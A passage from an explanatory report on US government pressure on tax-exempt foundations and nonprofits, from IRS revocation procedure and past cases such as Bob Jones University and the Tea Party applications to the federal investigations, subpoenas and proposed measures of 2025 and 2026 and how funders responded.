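- The Treasury secretary may make a request as a consequence of carrying out a change in tax policy.

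The law also does not cover the attorney general. Nor does it cover members of Congress, lower-ranking officials or private citizens, who may write to the IRS to suggest an audit. The agency receives about 7,000 such referrals a year.

A violation does not stop the audit either. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Latest Shot at Harvard Gives College Ammunition in Court* (2025), which covers one of several recent disputes in which critics have invoked the section, quotes a tax lawyer saying that it "just penalizes the actor that asks". The Justice Department, part of the same administration, would have to bring the case. A president could also claim the broad immunity for official acts that the Supreme Court recognised in 2024. And the section does not explicitly cover public remarks. Kennedy's answer in 1961 led officials to draw up an audit list within weeks, but a prosecutor would struggle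 to prove that the answer was a request.

### How the IRS revokes an exemption

The procedure for revocation probably protects charities better than section 7217 does, because no official can skip it just by giving an order.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed or taken | Exemption meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | IRS staff study returns and records, and may visit and hold interviews | Several months at least for a visit, often much longer | In force |
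| Proposed revocation | The IRS sends its reasons in a "30-day letter" | 30 days to protest, or longer by agreement | In force |
| Appeal | A separate IRS office hears the organisation and upholds or rejects the proposal | No fixed limit | In force |
| Final letter | The IRS publishes the revocation | 90 days to sue | Lost |
| Court | The organisation asks a court to declare that it qualifies | No fixed limit | Still lost unless the organisation wins |

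Most cases never get past the first stage. Tenenbaum's *How the IRS Can—and Cannot—Revoke Federal Tax-Exempt Status* explains that an examination can end with no change, written advice or an agreement to fix the problem. A former head of the IRS's exempt-organisations division told Bloomberg that the agency revokes less than 1 per cent of exemptions. Court challenges are rarer still. Shaw's *Inside Tax-exempt Status Audits, Revocation Challenges* describes a conference at which a judge said that only one of the more than 20,000 cases the Tax Court received in 2024 challenged a revocation.

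A contested case takes years. The IRS proposed revoking one unnamed organisation's tax-exempt status in March 2018 and released the ruling in December 2021 (*Determination Letter 202149012*, 2021). A charity that believes its audit is political must normally go through the audit and an appeal inside the IRS before a court will decide the question.

Donors can deduct their gifts until the IRS publishes the revocation. Blum, Rizek and Dawson (2025) explain in *The High Stakes of Section 501(c)(3) Tax-Exempt Status Revocation* that if the organisation sues in time, individuals can still deduct up to $1,000 in total for gifts made between publication and the court's first ruling against the organisation, even if it loses. Someone who gives $10,000 in that period can deduct all of it if the organisation wins, but only $1,000 if it loses. At a tax rate of 35 per cent, losing the other $9,000 in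 deductions costs the donor $3,150. This gives large donors a good reason to wait, though small donors risk little.

An organisation can lose its exemption more quickly in two cases. If it files no return for three years in a row, it loses the exemption automatically. If the government has designated it as terrorist, the IRS must suspend its exemption. No audit is required, and the group cannot contest the suspension in court. Congress wrote the suspension rule after the September 2001 attacks, with foreign groups in mind.

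### Bob Jones University

Procedure matters less if the grounds for revoking a tax exemption are vague. The Supreme Court's best-known decision on those grounds arose from school desegregation. In 1970 a federal court stopped the IRS from exempting private schools in Mississippi that discriminated by race, and the agency soon applied the same rule nationwide. Bob Jones University, a Christian college in South Carolina, admitted Black students by the mid-1970s but forbade interracial dating for religious reasons. The IRS revoked its exemption in 1976.

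In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the university by eight votes to one. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that Congress had exempted charities in the common-law sense, whose purposes could not be illegal or contrary to established public policy. He held that the government's interest in ending racial discrimination in education outweighed the burden on the university's exercise of religion. William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, agreed that Congress could deny exemptions to racially discriminatory schools, but thought that it had not done so and that the Court "should not legislate for Congress".

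Lawyers still disagree about how far the ruling goes. On a narrow reading, it covers little beyond racial discrimination in education. Burger relied on decades of agreement among Congress, the courts and presidents, and said the IRS should act only where there was no doubt about the policy. But the test does not mention race, so an administration could try to apply it to a different policy. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted against the university, worried about this. He thought tax exemptions helped protect groups that disagreed with the government, and he rejected any suggestion that charities had to act in harmony with official policy.

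Scholars have asked whether the ruling threatens single-sex schools or churches. Almost forty years after it, Duke tax professor Schmalbeck (2022) wrote that "for the most part, we are still wondering about these things." The narrow reading seems better, since a policy that changes with each president is hardly "established". A foundation that relied on this reading might still have to defend it in court.

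A related doctrine denies tax exemption to groups that engage in substantial illegal activity. In 1975 the IRS applied it to an anti-war group that encouraged civil disobedience. "Substantial" has no settled definition, as the tax scholar Ellen Aprill points out in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trump's Order to Investigate Liberal Groups Is Likely to Face Legal Challenges* (2025). She thinks the vagueness would protect a foundation whose money reached an illegal act indirectly and without its guidance.

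Bob Jones University stayed open after losing its tax exemption. A college can operate on tuition, which is not deductible whether or not the college is exempt. The university dropped its ban on interracial dating in 2000 and regained its exemption in 2017, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Tax-Exemption and Public Policy*.

### The Tea Party applications

The next big scandal concerned groups that were still applying for tax exemption. From 2010 the conservative Tea Party movement formed hundreds of local organisations. Many applied as "social welfare" groups under section 501(c)(4), which may take part in elections if that is not their main activity. The IRS had good reason to check how political they were, but its staff in Cincinnati picked out applications partly by looking for names with words such as "Tea Party" and "Patriots".

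In May 2013, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported on how the IRS had handled applications for tax-exempt status that it had flagged for possible political activity. Of the 296 applications his office reviewed, the IRS had approved 108 and rejected none, and applicants had withdrawn 28. The other 160 had been open for 206 to 1,138 days. The IRS had also asked many groups for information it did not need, including donors' names. The inspector general blamed bad management, and the officials he interviewed said that nobody outside the agency had influenced how they selected cases.

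House Republicans considered the IRS's handling of the applications a political campaign, as the title of *The Internal Revenue Service's Targeting of Conservative Tax-Exempt Applicants* (Issa 2014) shows. In 2015, both parties on the Senate Finance Committee agreed that the IRS had badly mismanaged the applications, but only the Republicans thought that the politics of Lois Lerner, the official in charge, had played a part. The Justice Department closed its investigation that October without charging anyone. A second report by the inspector general, in 2017, found that the IRS had also singled out groups with names like "Progressive" and "Occupy". That weakens the claim that the agency targeted only conservatives, though the delays of 2010 to 2012 mostly affected them.

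The Trump administration settled two lawsuits in October 2017. The IRS apologised to 41 groups in one settlement, and the government agreed in the other to pay $3.5 million to a class of more than 400 groups, about $8,000 each before legal fees.

The 28 withdrawals suggest that the delays chilled some groups, but the figures do not include the groups' reasons for giving up. A social welfare group could legally operate without waiting for the IRS's approval, so one that cut back its work because it worried about the agency's questions fits the definition of a chilling effect well. Kevin Kookogey, who wanted to teach conservative political thought to students in Tennessee, told a House committee in 2013 that the delay had cost his group a $30,000 grant. His group had applied for 501(c)(3) status, so the loss was partly due to the rules on grants to organisations without it, but it is still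 a clear case of a conservative project losing foundation money because of how the IRS behaved.

According to Bloomberg, the IRS avoided enforcing the rules on exempt organisations for much of the decade after the scandal, partly because of it. In 2015 Congress let new social welfare groups simply notify the IRS that they existed. The change reduced the risk of politically biased questions for future applicants but also weakened the public's protection against groups that abused their exemption.

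### Subpoenas and donor lists

Section 7217 does not apply to Congress. The courts set the main limits on congressional investigations, and those limits are weak. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), a union organiser had answered the House Un-American Activities Committee's questions about himself but would not name people who had left the Communist Party. The Supreme Court threw out his contempt conviction because the committee had never made clear how its questions related to the subject of the inquiry. Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the Court upheld a similar conviction, holding that Congress's need for information outweighed the witness's rights.

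*Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) is the main reason recipients cannot ask a court to quash a congressional subpoena. The fund supported coffeehouses and underground newspapers near military bases. In 1970 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which had investigated the Institute of Pacific Relations two decades earlier, subpoenaed the fund's bank records. The fund argued that this would expose its donors. The Court held that the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over legitimate legislative work, so judges could not block the subpoena. The fund also could not refuse to comply and then defend itself against a contempt charge, because its bank held the records.

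Donor lists get stronger protection when a state demands them. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state's attorney general demanded the names of the civil rights group's members there. The NAACP showed that people exposed as members had lost jobs and received threats, and the Supreme Court ruled for it unanimously. *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the 2021 ruling against California, extended this protection to a conservative charity's donors. A government that demands donors' names must now have an important reason and tailor the demand narrowly to it. California collected the names of major donors from tens of thousands of charities every year but hardly ever used them to open an investigation. It had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online.

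In defending its 2026 subpoenas, the House Ways and Means Committee dismissed both rulings as cases in which the government had no legitimate interest. That is wrong about *Bonta*, where the Court accepted that preventing charity fraud was important but objected to the breadth of California's disclosure requirement. The committee's narrower requests might still pass that test. The rulings protect grantees more than private foundations, which already have to name their donors on public tax returns.

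### Pressure through intermediaries

Officials can also hurt an organisation by pressuring the companies it depends on. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she had also privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

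In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that a New York regulator violated the First Amendment if, as alleged, she coerced companies she regulated into cutting ties with the National Rifle Association because of its views. Officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use the power of their office to coerce others into punishing it for its views. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering what the official said, what power she had over the listener, whether the listener took it as a threat and whether she mentioned consequences. The same reasoning would apply to an official who threatened the sponsor of a donor-advised fund to make it drop a charity. It would not help a charity if the sponsor acted out of caution after reading the news, without any threat from an official.

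### Winning late

Organisations that won, or at least forced a settlement, waited years for it.

| Organisation | What the government did | How it ended | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Pacific Relations | Revoked its exemption in 1955 | Won in 1959, dissolved in 1960 | 4 |
| NAACP in Alabama | Barred it from working in the state in 1956 | Returned in 1964, after several trips to the Supreme Court | 8 |
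| Tea Party groups | Held up their applications from 2010 | Apology and $3.5 million in 2017 | 7 |
| Americans for Prosperity Foundation | Demanded its donors' names; it sued in 2014 | Won in 2021 | 7 |
| NRA | Pressed its insurers and banks in 2018 | Won in 2024, but an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from paying damages | 7 |

An official accused of violating a group's rights may face little personal risk. In the NRA's case, the appeals court accepted that the NRA had described a violation of its rights, but found that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to hold Vullo personally liable.

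A large foundation can wait seven years for a court victory. The hypothetical foundation with $1 billion dropped its $200,000 grant partly because it might lose its exemption for good. If it were certain that a court would restore the exemption, it would have to count only the $2 million for lawyers and staff time. The expected cost of making the grant would fall from $119,000 to $60,000, less than the $100,000 the foundation thinks the grant is worth, so it would make the grant. A small charity that lives on donations would benefit less from winning after seven years, because it has to pay its staff in the meantime and cannot recover the gifts it missed when donors left.

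## Federal action against foundations and nonprofits in 2025 and 2026

On 21 January 2025, President Trump ordered every federal agency to choose up to nine organisations that it might investigate over diversity programmes he considered illegal discrimination. Agencies could choose foundations with assets of at least $500 million, as well as large companies, universities and professional associations. The attorney general was to report on the plans to the White House rather than the public, so a large foundation could not tell whether an agency had chosen it. A federal judge blocked much of the order in February, and an appeals court let it take effect again in March.

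Over the next two years, federal officials and Republican committee chairmen threatened foundations and other nonprofits many more times. The table separates threats and unfinished plans from formal steps.

| Date | Measure | Kind | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Order to list large foundations for diversity inquiries | Formal step | No public penalty on a foundation |
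| April and May 2025 | Trump's calls to end Harvard's exemption | Threat | No published revocation |
| May 2025 | Tax of up to 10% on foundations' investment income | Bill | Defeated in the Senate |
| May 2025 | Clause on "terrorist supporting" organisations | Bill | Removed before the House vote |
| September 2025 | Justice Department directive on the Open Society Foundations | Formal step | No public charges |
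| September and December 2025 | Presidential memorandum NSPM-7 and the attorney general's instructions | Formal step | In force |
| April 2026 | Indictment of the Southern Poverty Law Center | Formal step | No conviction |
| July 2026 | Subpoenas to The People's Forum and two other groups | Formal step | Dispute unresolved |
| August 2026 | Treasury plan to revoke exemptions | Reported plan | No published revocation |
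| November 2026 | Draft order to suspend exemptions at once | Reported plan | Unsigned in mid-November |
| November 2026 | At least four criminal investigations by the IRS | Formal step | Targets not public |

No major foundation had lost its tax exemption by early December 2026. The IRS must publish revocations, but audits and proposed revocations are confidential, so the agency could be well into a case without the public knowing.

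### Two measures that Congress dropped

In April 2024 the House voted 382 to 11 to let the Treasury secretary suspend the tax exemption of a "terrorist supporting organization", defined as a group that had given more than a trivial amount of material support to a terrorist organisation in the previous three years. Supporters wanted a faster way to act against American charities that financed groups such as Hamas. That November, after Trump's election, the House passed the measure again in H.R. 9495, but only by 219 votes to 184. Since the text had hardly changed, most of the Democrats who switched sides were probably thinking about who would use the power.

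Under H.R. 9495, the Treasury secretary would have had to give a group 90 days' notice, during which it could dispute the finding that it had supported terrorists or try to get the money back. The group could also have gone to court, but the secretary could have withheld evidence on national security grounds. Opponents pointed out that supporting terrorists was already a crime, which prosecutors had to prove to a jury.

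The Senate did not pass either bill. In May 2025 the House Ways and Means Committee put the clause into the Republicans' large tax bill, but Republicans took it out before the House passed that bill on 22 May. The clause would have been hard to keep in the Senate anyway, because the procedure that protected the bill from a filibuster excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget.

The same bill contained a much larger tax on foundations. The rate would have stayed at 1.39 per cent for foundations with assets below $50 million, but risen to 2.78 per cent from $50 million, 5 per cent from $250 million and 10 per cent from $5 billion. The examples below assume that each foundation earns 5 per cent on its assets.

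| Assets | Investment income | Tax at 1.39% | Rate in the House bill | Tax under the House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | $13,900 | 1.39% | $13,900 |
| $100 million | $5 million | $69,500 | 2.78% | $139,000 |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $695,000 | 5% | $2.5 million |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $6.95 million | 10% | $50 million |

The largest foundation in the table would have paid about $43 million more each year. The law lets a foundation subtract this tax from its required payout, so it could have cut its grants by the same amount, nearly 9 per cent of the $500 million it otherwise had to spend. The rate applied to all of a foundation's investment income, so the tax would have doubled for a foundation whose assets grew from just under $5 billion to just over it.

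The House passed the foundation tax, which would have fallen on conservative and liberal foundations alike. The Senate left it out of its version in June, and Trump signed the final law without it on 4 July. Congress did raise the tax on the investment income of the richest universities, to as much as 8 per cent.

### From Harvard to the Open Society Foundations

Trump's threats against particular institutions began with Harvard. On 15 April 2025 he suggested that it should lose its tax exemption and be "Taxed as a Political Entity". He repeated the call on 2 May. He objected to Harvard's diversity policies in admissions and accused it of tolerating antisemitism. According to a letter from two Democrats, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), IRS head Frank Bisignano later testified that the agency had "never" acted on the president's remarks about his opponents.

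In August 2025 Trump wrote that George Soros, the financier who founded the Open Society Foundations, and his son Alex should face racketeering charges for supporting violent protests. Open Society is one of the largest American funders of human rights and liberal causes. On 10 September a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Prosecutors charged a 22-year-old man and did not allege that any organisation had helped him.

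Administration officials nevertheless promised to act against groups they said promoted political violence. Bloomberg Government's *How the Trump Administration Could Target Nonprofits, Explained* (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance singled out Open Society and the Ford Foundation. He accused them of funding a magazine whose article about Kirk he found disgusting.

On 25 September The New York Times reported that the Justice Department had told federal prosecutors to draw up plans to investigate Open Society. The office of the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, sent the instruction to prosecutors in California, New York, Maryland, Chicago, Detroit and Washington, according to Blaze Media, a conservative outlet. The possible charges ranged from racketeering to material support for terrorism (Mersie, 2025, *Trump's scrutiny of nonprofits escalates, with Soros' OSF at the center*).

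The Capital Research Center had just alleged, in a 95-page report on Open Society's grants, that at least $23.3 million had gone to seven groups that "directly assist domestic terrorism and criminality" in the United States, Blaze Media reported. Even if some members of those groups broke the law, a grant is weak evidence that the funder committed a crime. To convict a funder of material support for an attack inside the United States, prosecutors generally have to show that it knew or intended that its money would help carry out a particular kind of crime.

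### NSPM-7

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on the day the news about Open Society broke. The memorandum directs agencies to investigate the funding of what it calls domestic terrorism and organised political violence. Trump's stated reasons were Kirk's murder, the attempts on his own life, the killing of a health insurance executive and attacks on immigration officers.

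The memorandum gives the FBI's joint terrorism task forces, which combine federal agents and local police, the lead role in investigating people who commit political violence and the organisations and donors behind them. The IRS commissioner must ensure that no tax-exempt organisation is "directly or indirectly financing political violence or domestic terrorism" and refer offenders to the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Vow to Amp Up Audits Puts Tax-Exempt Entities in Crosshairs* (2025).

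Trump's memorandum NSPM-7 matters mainly because it guides where investigators look. It links political violence to beliefs that include "anti-capitalism" and "anti-Christianity", along with extreme views on migration, race and gender. It did not create a new crime or a new ground for revoking tax-exempt status, and a president cannot do either by memorandum. Federal law defines domestic terrorism, but there is no official list of domestic terrorist groups like the State Department's list of foreign ones.

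It is unclear what "indirectly financing" covers. A foundation might give general support to a civil rights group that helps to organise a march, and so pay a small part of the cost of an event where a few marchers throw bottles at the police. In September 2026, Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, and Raphael Warnock of Georgia asked the Treasury how close the connection between the funding and the violence had to be, and whether the funder had to know about the violence or intend it.

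On 4 December 2025, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, issued instructions for carrying out NSPM-7. She told law enforcement agencies to identify the financial sponsors of "Antifa-aligned extremists" and to pursue any tax crimes. Antifa is a left-wing movement with no central organisation, and Trump had declared it a domestic terrorist organisation that September. Bondi also told the agencies to search their existing files for intelligence on antifa groups and send it to the FBI, according to CBS News. A grant made years before the memorandum could therefore attract attention.

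### What the committees investigated

Congressional Republicans were investigating nonprofits before Kirk's death and continued throughout 2026. By 19 November 2026, ICNL's list of letters, subpoenas and reports from the current Congress had 155 entries, 87 from 2025 and 68 from 2026. One entry can cover many recipients. In June 2025, for example, the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to more than 200 organisations that it said had helped migrants.

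In 2025 about a quarter of the entries concerned discrimination, mostly alleged antisemitism at universities, but only three did in 2026. The share concerning foreign influence rose from about a fifth to two-fifths. Environmental groups appear in both years, and several of the latest letters concern data centres and AI.

None of the eight subpoena entries names a private foundation. They went to ActBlue, which processes donations to Democrats, two universities, a law firm, the Southern Poverty Law Center, The People's Forum with two related groups, and the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large liberal funder that is neither a private foundation nor a 501(c)(3) charity. The best-known foundations received letters:

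| Funder | Date | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Philanthropies | July 2025, September 2026 | House Oversight | Climate lawsuits; later also alleged Chinese interests |
| Rockefeller Brothers Fund | September 2025 | House Judiciary | Federal money and groups with alleged terrorist ties |
| Gates Foundation, Ford Foundation, Rockefeller Brothers Fund | October 2025 | Senate Judiciary | Alleged funding of the Chinese Communist Party and its allies |
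| Open Society Foundations | November 2025 | House Judiciary | Alleged links to antifa |

Jason Smith of Missouri, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, has gone furthest in seeking to revoke nonprofits' tax exemptions. In September 2024 he asked the IRS to revoke those of nine organisations, and in October 2025 he asked again, this time citing NSPM-7. Most of the nine support Palestinian causes, but the list also includes the Tides Foundation, a San Francisco grantmaker and fiscal sponsor, which receives and manages money for projects without their own exemption. Smith accused the groups of stirring up antisemitic unrest or having links to terrorists, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ways and Means Committee pushes for tax revocation of several nonprofit organizations*. Fox News reported that by January 2026 the committee had referred 11 organisations to the Treasury, and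 that all 11 denied wrongdoing.

In March 2025 Smith's committee asked the IRS to revoke the tax exemption of the New Georgia Project, a voter registration group, which shut down later that year. Georgia's ethics commission had already found that the group made illegal contributions to a 2018 campaign for governor, and the group and its political arm had agreed to a $300,000 fine. The closure is therefore poor evidence of the effect of a congressional letter on its own.

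Smith's main investigation in 2026 concerned Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur living in Shanghai. Singham has been the main donor to The People's Forum, and the committee suspects links between his network and the Chinese Communist Party. In July the committee subpoenaed The People's Forum, the news outlet BreakThrough News and the research institute Tricontinental for records of foreign money, their communications with Singham and the projects they sponsored. The committee said it wanted to know whether the rules on tax exemption adequately addressed foreign control. In October it wrote to them again, apparently threatening to make their staff testify.

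Several committees have also raised the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people doing political work in the United States for foreign governments, parties or other foreign principals to register. Taking money from an American who lives in China does not by itself make a group a foreign agent. Investigators would have to show that the group was working for a foreign principal, and Singham's communications could help establish whether it was. The committee's request for those records is easier to defend than its September 2025 demand that The People's Forum name every donor who had given more than $5,000 since 2017.

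### The Southern Poverty Law Center

The Justice Department's most severe action against a well-known nonprofit was its April 2026 indictment of the Southern Poverty Law Center. The 11 counts include wire fraud, false statements to a bank and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors allege that the centre told donors it was fighting violent hate groups while secretly paying some of their leaders. The centre had paid informants inside such groups.

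The House Judiciary Committee asked for the centre's records two days after news of the indictment and issued a subpoena in May. In June six Republican representatives urged the Treasury to revoke the centre's tax exemption. They cited the indictment but also objected to the centre's opinions, complaining that it had targeted conservative groups.

The centre asked the court to dismiss the charges as vindictive. According to a report linked in *An Ideologically Driven Plan To Target Nonprofits* (Olson, 2026), a judge refused to dismiss the indictment. Olson, a legal scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks the case rests on facts that few other groups share. A foundation that does not run informants has little reason to expect the same charges, but it may still worry about funding an organisation that prosecutors could indict.

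### The Treasury plan

On 27 August 2026 the New York Post reported that aides to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were drafting a plan to review left-wing nonprofits and revoke the tax exemptions of those that broke the rules. The targets included Open Society, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group. According to Kuttner, a liberal columnist at The American Prospect, the plan also covered several groups that campaign against large companies and the Service Employees International Union, a major trade union.

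Officials wanted to finish "a good chunk of the crackdown" before the November elections, and one complained to the Post that some people were "moving too slowly at the IRS". No revocation was published before the elections, which is unsurprising because a contested case takes years.

Franey (2026), in *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit, Southern Poverty Law Center*, estimated how much tax the three organisations would have owed for 2024 at the 21 per cent corporate rate:

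| Organisation | Tax at 21% |
|---|---|
| Soros network | $163.6 million |
| 17 CAIR chapters | $860,000 |
| Southern Poverty Law Center | $354,000 |

The Soros figure implies taxable income of about $779 million. Private foundations already pay the 1.39 per cent tax, so if all that income came from investments, the network's tax would have risen by about $153 million. Investment profits vary widely, so another year's figure could be much higher or lower.

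The other two organisations' tax bills are small, so tax is not their main problem. Samuel Handwerger, a tax specialist at the University of Maryland, told the Post that he would rank "bank de-risking first" among the dangers to such groups, meaning that banks might close their accounts to avoid trouble. He put nervous donors and grantmakers second, the cost of an audit third and revocation "a distant fourth". If he is right, the administration can do most of the damage to these groups without winning a case.

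The Post reported that the plan relied partly on a 2025 order about nonprofits with a "substantial illegal purpose". The phrase comes from a March 2025 order on which employers' staff qualify for student loan forgiveness, though House Democrats took the reference to mean NSPM-7. The March order did not change tax-exemption rules. The IRS already denies exemption to groups whose illegal activity is substantial, but it would have to show that each organisation met that test.

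The plan also raises a question under section 7217, which forbids most senior officials to ask the IRS to investigate a particular taxpayer. Bessent was both Treasury secretary and acting commissioner of the IRS in January 2026, so an official whom the law was meant to keep out of audits was running the agency that conducts them. Bisignano denied to Congress that anyone in the administration had suggested he scrutinise particular groups for their views, according to Capitol Releases. He also committed "100 percent" to avoiding political audits. But in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett (2026), House Democrats complained that he had answered none of the 16 questions they sent him in April.

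Protect Democracy sued the Treasury and the IRS in 2026, accusing the administration of illegally using the tax code against its political opponents. The lawsuit lets critics challenge the policy before the IRS revokes any group's tax-exempt status, which an individual charity normally cannot do.

### A faster way to suspend an exemption

In November The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had spent months on an executive order that would avoid the slow procedure for revoking tax exemptions. Under the plan, as Kelty (2026) summarises it in *Trump plots 'very consequential' power grab against hand-picked 'domestic groups'*, Trump would name certain nonprofits as having terrorist ties. Their exemptions would then be suspended automatically under section 501(p) of the tax code, which applies to designated terrorist groups. The White House had denied in April that it was working on such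 an order, according to Executive Watch (2026), in *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations*.

Presidents have used section 501(p) with lists of foreign terrorists and with sanctions, which rest on emergency powers over foreign threats. The section also covers a group that the president identifies as supporting terrorism in an order issued under "any Federal law", if the order mentions section 501(p). The administration would probably rely on this wording to act against a purely American group, but it would need a federal law that authorizes such an order. No court has ruled on whether one exists.

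A group could contest the label only by bringing a separate lawsuit, in which the government might keep some of its evidence classified. Donors would stay away in the meantime. The order would be harsher than H.R. 9495 in one respect, because the bill offered 90 days' notice.

The order was still under consideration on 16 November, according to *Draconian Trump Executive Order Could Strip Art Orgs of Nonprofit Status* (Lee, 2026). People familiar with the discussions had told the Journal that Trump might not sign it.

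### Criminal investigations at the IRS

The administration has also moved some of the IRS's work on nonprofits from civil audits to criminal investigation. Unlike an audit, a criminal investigation can go on for months without its target knowing, and agents can obtain bank records through a grand jury. But to convict, prosecutors must prove a deliberate crime beyond a reasonable doubt, which is harder than showing that a charity failed to meet the conditions of its tax exemption.

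The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that the administration planned to make cases against nonprofits easier to open, and that a senior IRS official had drawn up a list of possible targets. Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee asked the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration to investigate. By March 2026 the FBI was setting up a command centre to investigate nonprofits, with IRS criminal investigators on one-year assignments. In April IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano told senators that 15 IRS employees were working on domestic terrorism at the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Moves Workers to DOJ for Domestic Terrorism Task Force* (2026).

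On 17 November 2026 The New York Times reported on an internal IRS memo showing that the agency had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the crackdown. The pages the newspaper saw did not name the targets, and it could not determine whether the investigations were still open, according to Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026).

The memo also described the IRS's work with the FBI on protests outside Delaney Hall, an immigration jail in Newark, New Jersey. IRS officials examined protesters' financial information, including records from the payment app Venmo, and reviewed organisations that the administration believed were funding the demonstrations (Walker, 2026, *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups*). This is the clearest public evidence that investigators applying NSPM-7 have moved from examining a protest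 to examining its supposed funders. It does not show that any of those funders committed a crime, or that a large foundation was among them.

The current effort began with a public order from the president, so it can frighten foundations that investigators never contact. The IRS's Special Service Staff, by contrast, operated in secret from 1969 to 1973.

### Reasons and objections

Officials have defended these actions as law enforcement and as protection for taxpayers. An IRS spokesperson told CBS News that the agency was helping to investigate people and organisations that "may be funding domestic terrorism or political violence". In January 2026 all 26 Republicans on the Ways and Means Committee asked the IRS to abandon what they called its "laissez-faire approach". Their chief example was Feeding Our Future, a Minnesota charity whose officials helped steal about $250 million meant for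 children's meals. That case justifies closer checks on charities that spend federal money, but prosecutors tried the suspects under ordinary fraud laws, and the case did not involve private foundation grants.

Some of the new scrutiny applies to charities of every political leaning. The Treasury Department announced changes to what charities must report about government grants and contracts and about fiscal sponsorship. Smith's committee questioned the heads of nonprofit hospital systems and asked the Future Farmers of America about its ties to a Chinese-owned seed company. The investigations of funders are much less balanced. ICNL's list has 22 entries from this Congress about funders, and none targets a conservative foundation.

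Conservatives and libertarians have objected too. Olson calls the Treasury plan "dangerous and constitutionally suspect" and suggests that officials' insults, such as Vance's comparison of several leading nonprofits to a cancer, could later help nonprofits prove bias in court. Lawson Bader, who runs DonorsTrust, a donor-advised fund sponsor popular with conservatives, has publicly defended the right of Open Society and Ford not to be investigated without evidence of a crime. In June 2026 he appeared on a Cato panel with John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, which supports many progressive causes. Both men warned against government pressure on donors. Bader has a practical reason for this position, because a Democratic administration could use the same powers against his donors.

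Wyden and Warnock accept that organisations that break the rules should lose their exemptions whatever their politics. They object to how officials chose the targets, and on the reported facts their objection is strong. The Post described a list of liberal organisations and an election deadline, which has no bearing on whether a charity has obeyed the tax code, but it did not report a specific tax violation by Open Society.

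### The committees from January 2027

Democrats take over the committees in January and have not yet formally chosen the chairs. The senior Democrat on a committee usually becomes chair, so the likely chairs are Richard Neal at Ways and Means, Jamie Raskin at House Judiciary, Robert Garcia at House Oversight and Wyden at Senate Finance. Senate Judiciary needs a new Democratic leader because Dick Durbin is retiring.

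House subpoenas expire with the Congress that issued them, so The People's Forum may never have to hand over its records to Smith. Wyden will be able to seek subpoenas for the Treasury documents he could only request in September. The change of control will not stop the prosecution of the Southern Poverty Law Center or the IRS's criminal investigations. Trump can keep NSPM-7 in force, or sign the draft order, until his term ends in January 2029.

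## How funders responded in 2025 and 2026

Funders reacted to the federal campaign against nonprofits in opposite ways. One large foreign foundation stopped funding American organisations, and some American funders avoided words or grantees that might attract attention. Others gave more money than usual and promised publicly to stand by their grantees. The defiance is better documented than the retreat because foundations that sign open letters want people to notice, unlike those that quietly turn down applicants.

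### A British donor leaves

On 8 October 2025 the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, which the British hedge fund manager Christopher Hohn started in London in 2002, announced that it would redirect its funding from American nonprofits to groups based elsewhere. The foundation has $6.1 billion in assets, according to Hedgeweek's *Hohn’s $6.1bn hedge fund foundation freezes US grants*, and has given $5 billion to health, climate and child protection programmes, according to Time's *Christopher Hohn*. Its *Update for our partners* (2025) said the foundation was "no longer confident in our understanding of the US policy environment" for foreign funders. The board called the move a precaution that would last until the authorities clarified the rules and their enforcement.

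The foundation does not publish a total for its grants to the United States. Devex's *Major foundation pauses grants to US, citing unclear policy changes* lists four American recipients from 2024: the Rockefeller Foundation ($12.7 million), PATH ($7.3 million), Piramal Foundation USA ($7.1 million) and the Carter Center ($6 million). Together they received $33.1 million, about 5 per cent of the foundation's $640 million in grants that year.

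Both the timing and the foundation's own explanation point to scrutiny as the cause. The announcement came 13 days after President Trump signed NSPM-7. It also followed a report by the watchdog group Americans for Public Trust on $553 million of the foundation's grants, according to Fox Business' *British billionaire cuts off funding to left-wing groups*. The foundation cited doubt about what the rules were, rather than a rule that forbade its grants, so the decision fits the definition of a chilling effect. Which threat worried the board is less clear, and a critic quoted by Giving Compass complained that grantees never learned what risk justified such an abrupt end.

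Leaving also required this foundation to give up fairly little, because it had mostly used American groups to run programmes in other countries. Groups based elsewhere could take over many of those programmes, so the causes may have kept most of the money that the American organisations lost. A foundation that pays for work inside the United States, such as voter registration in Georgia, does not have this option because the work cannot move abroad.

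### Quieter about race

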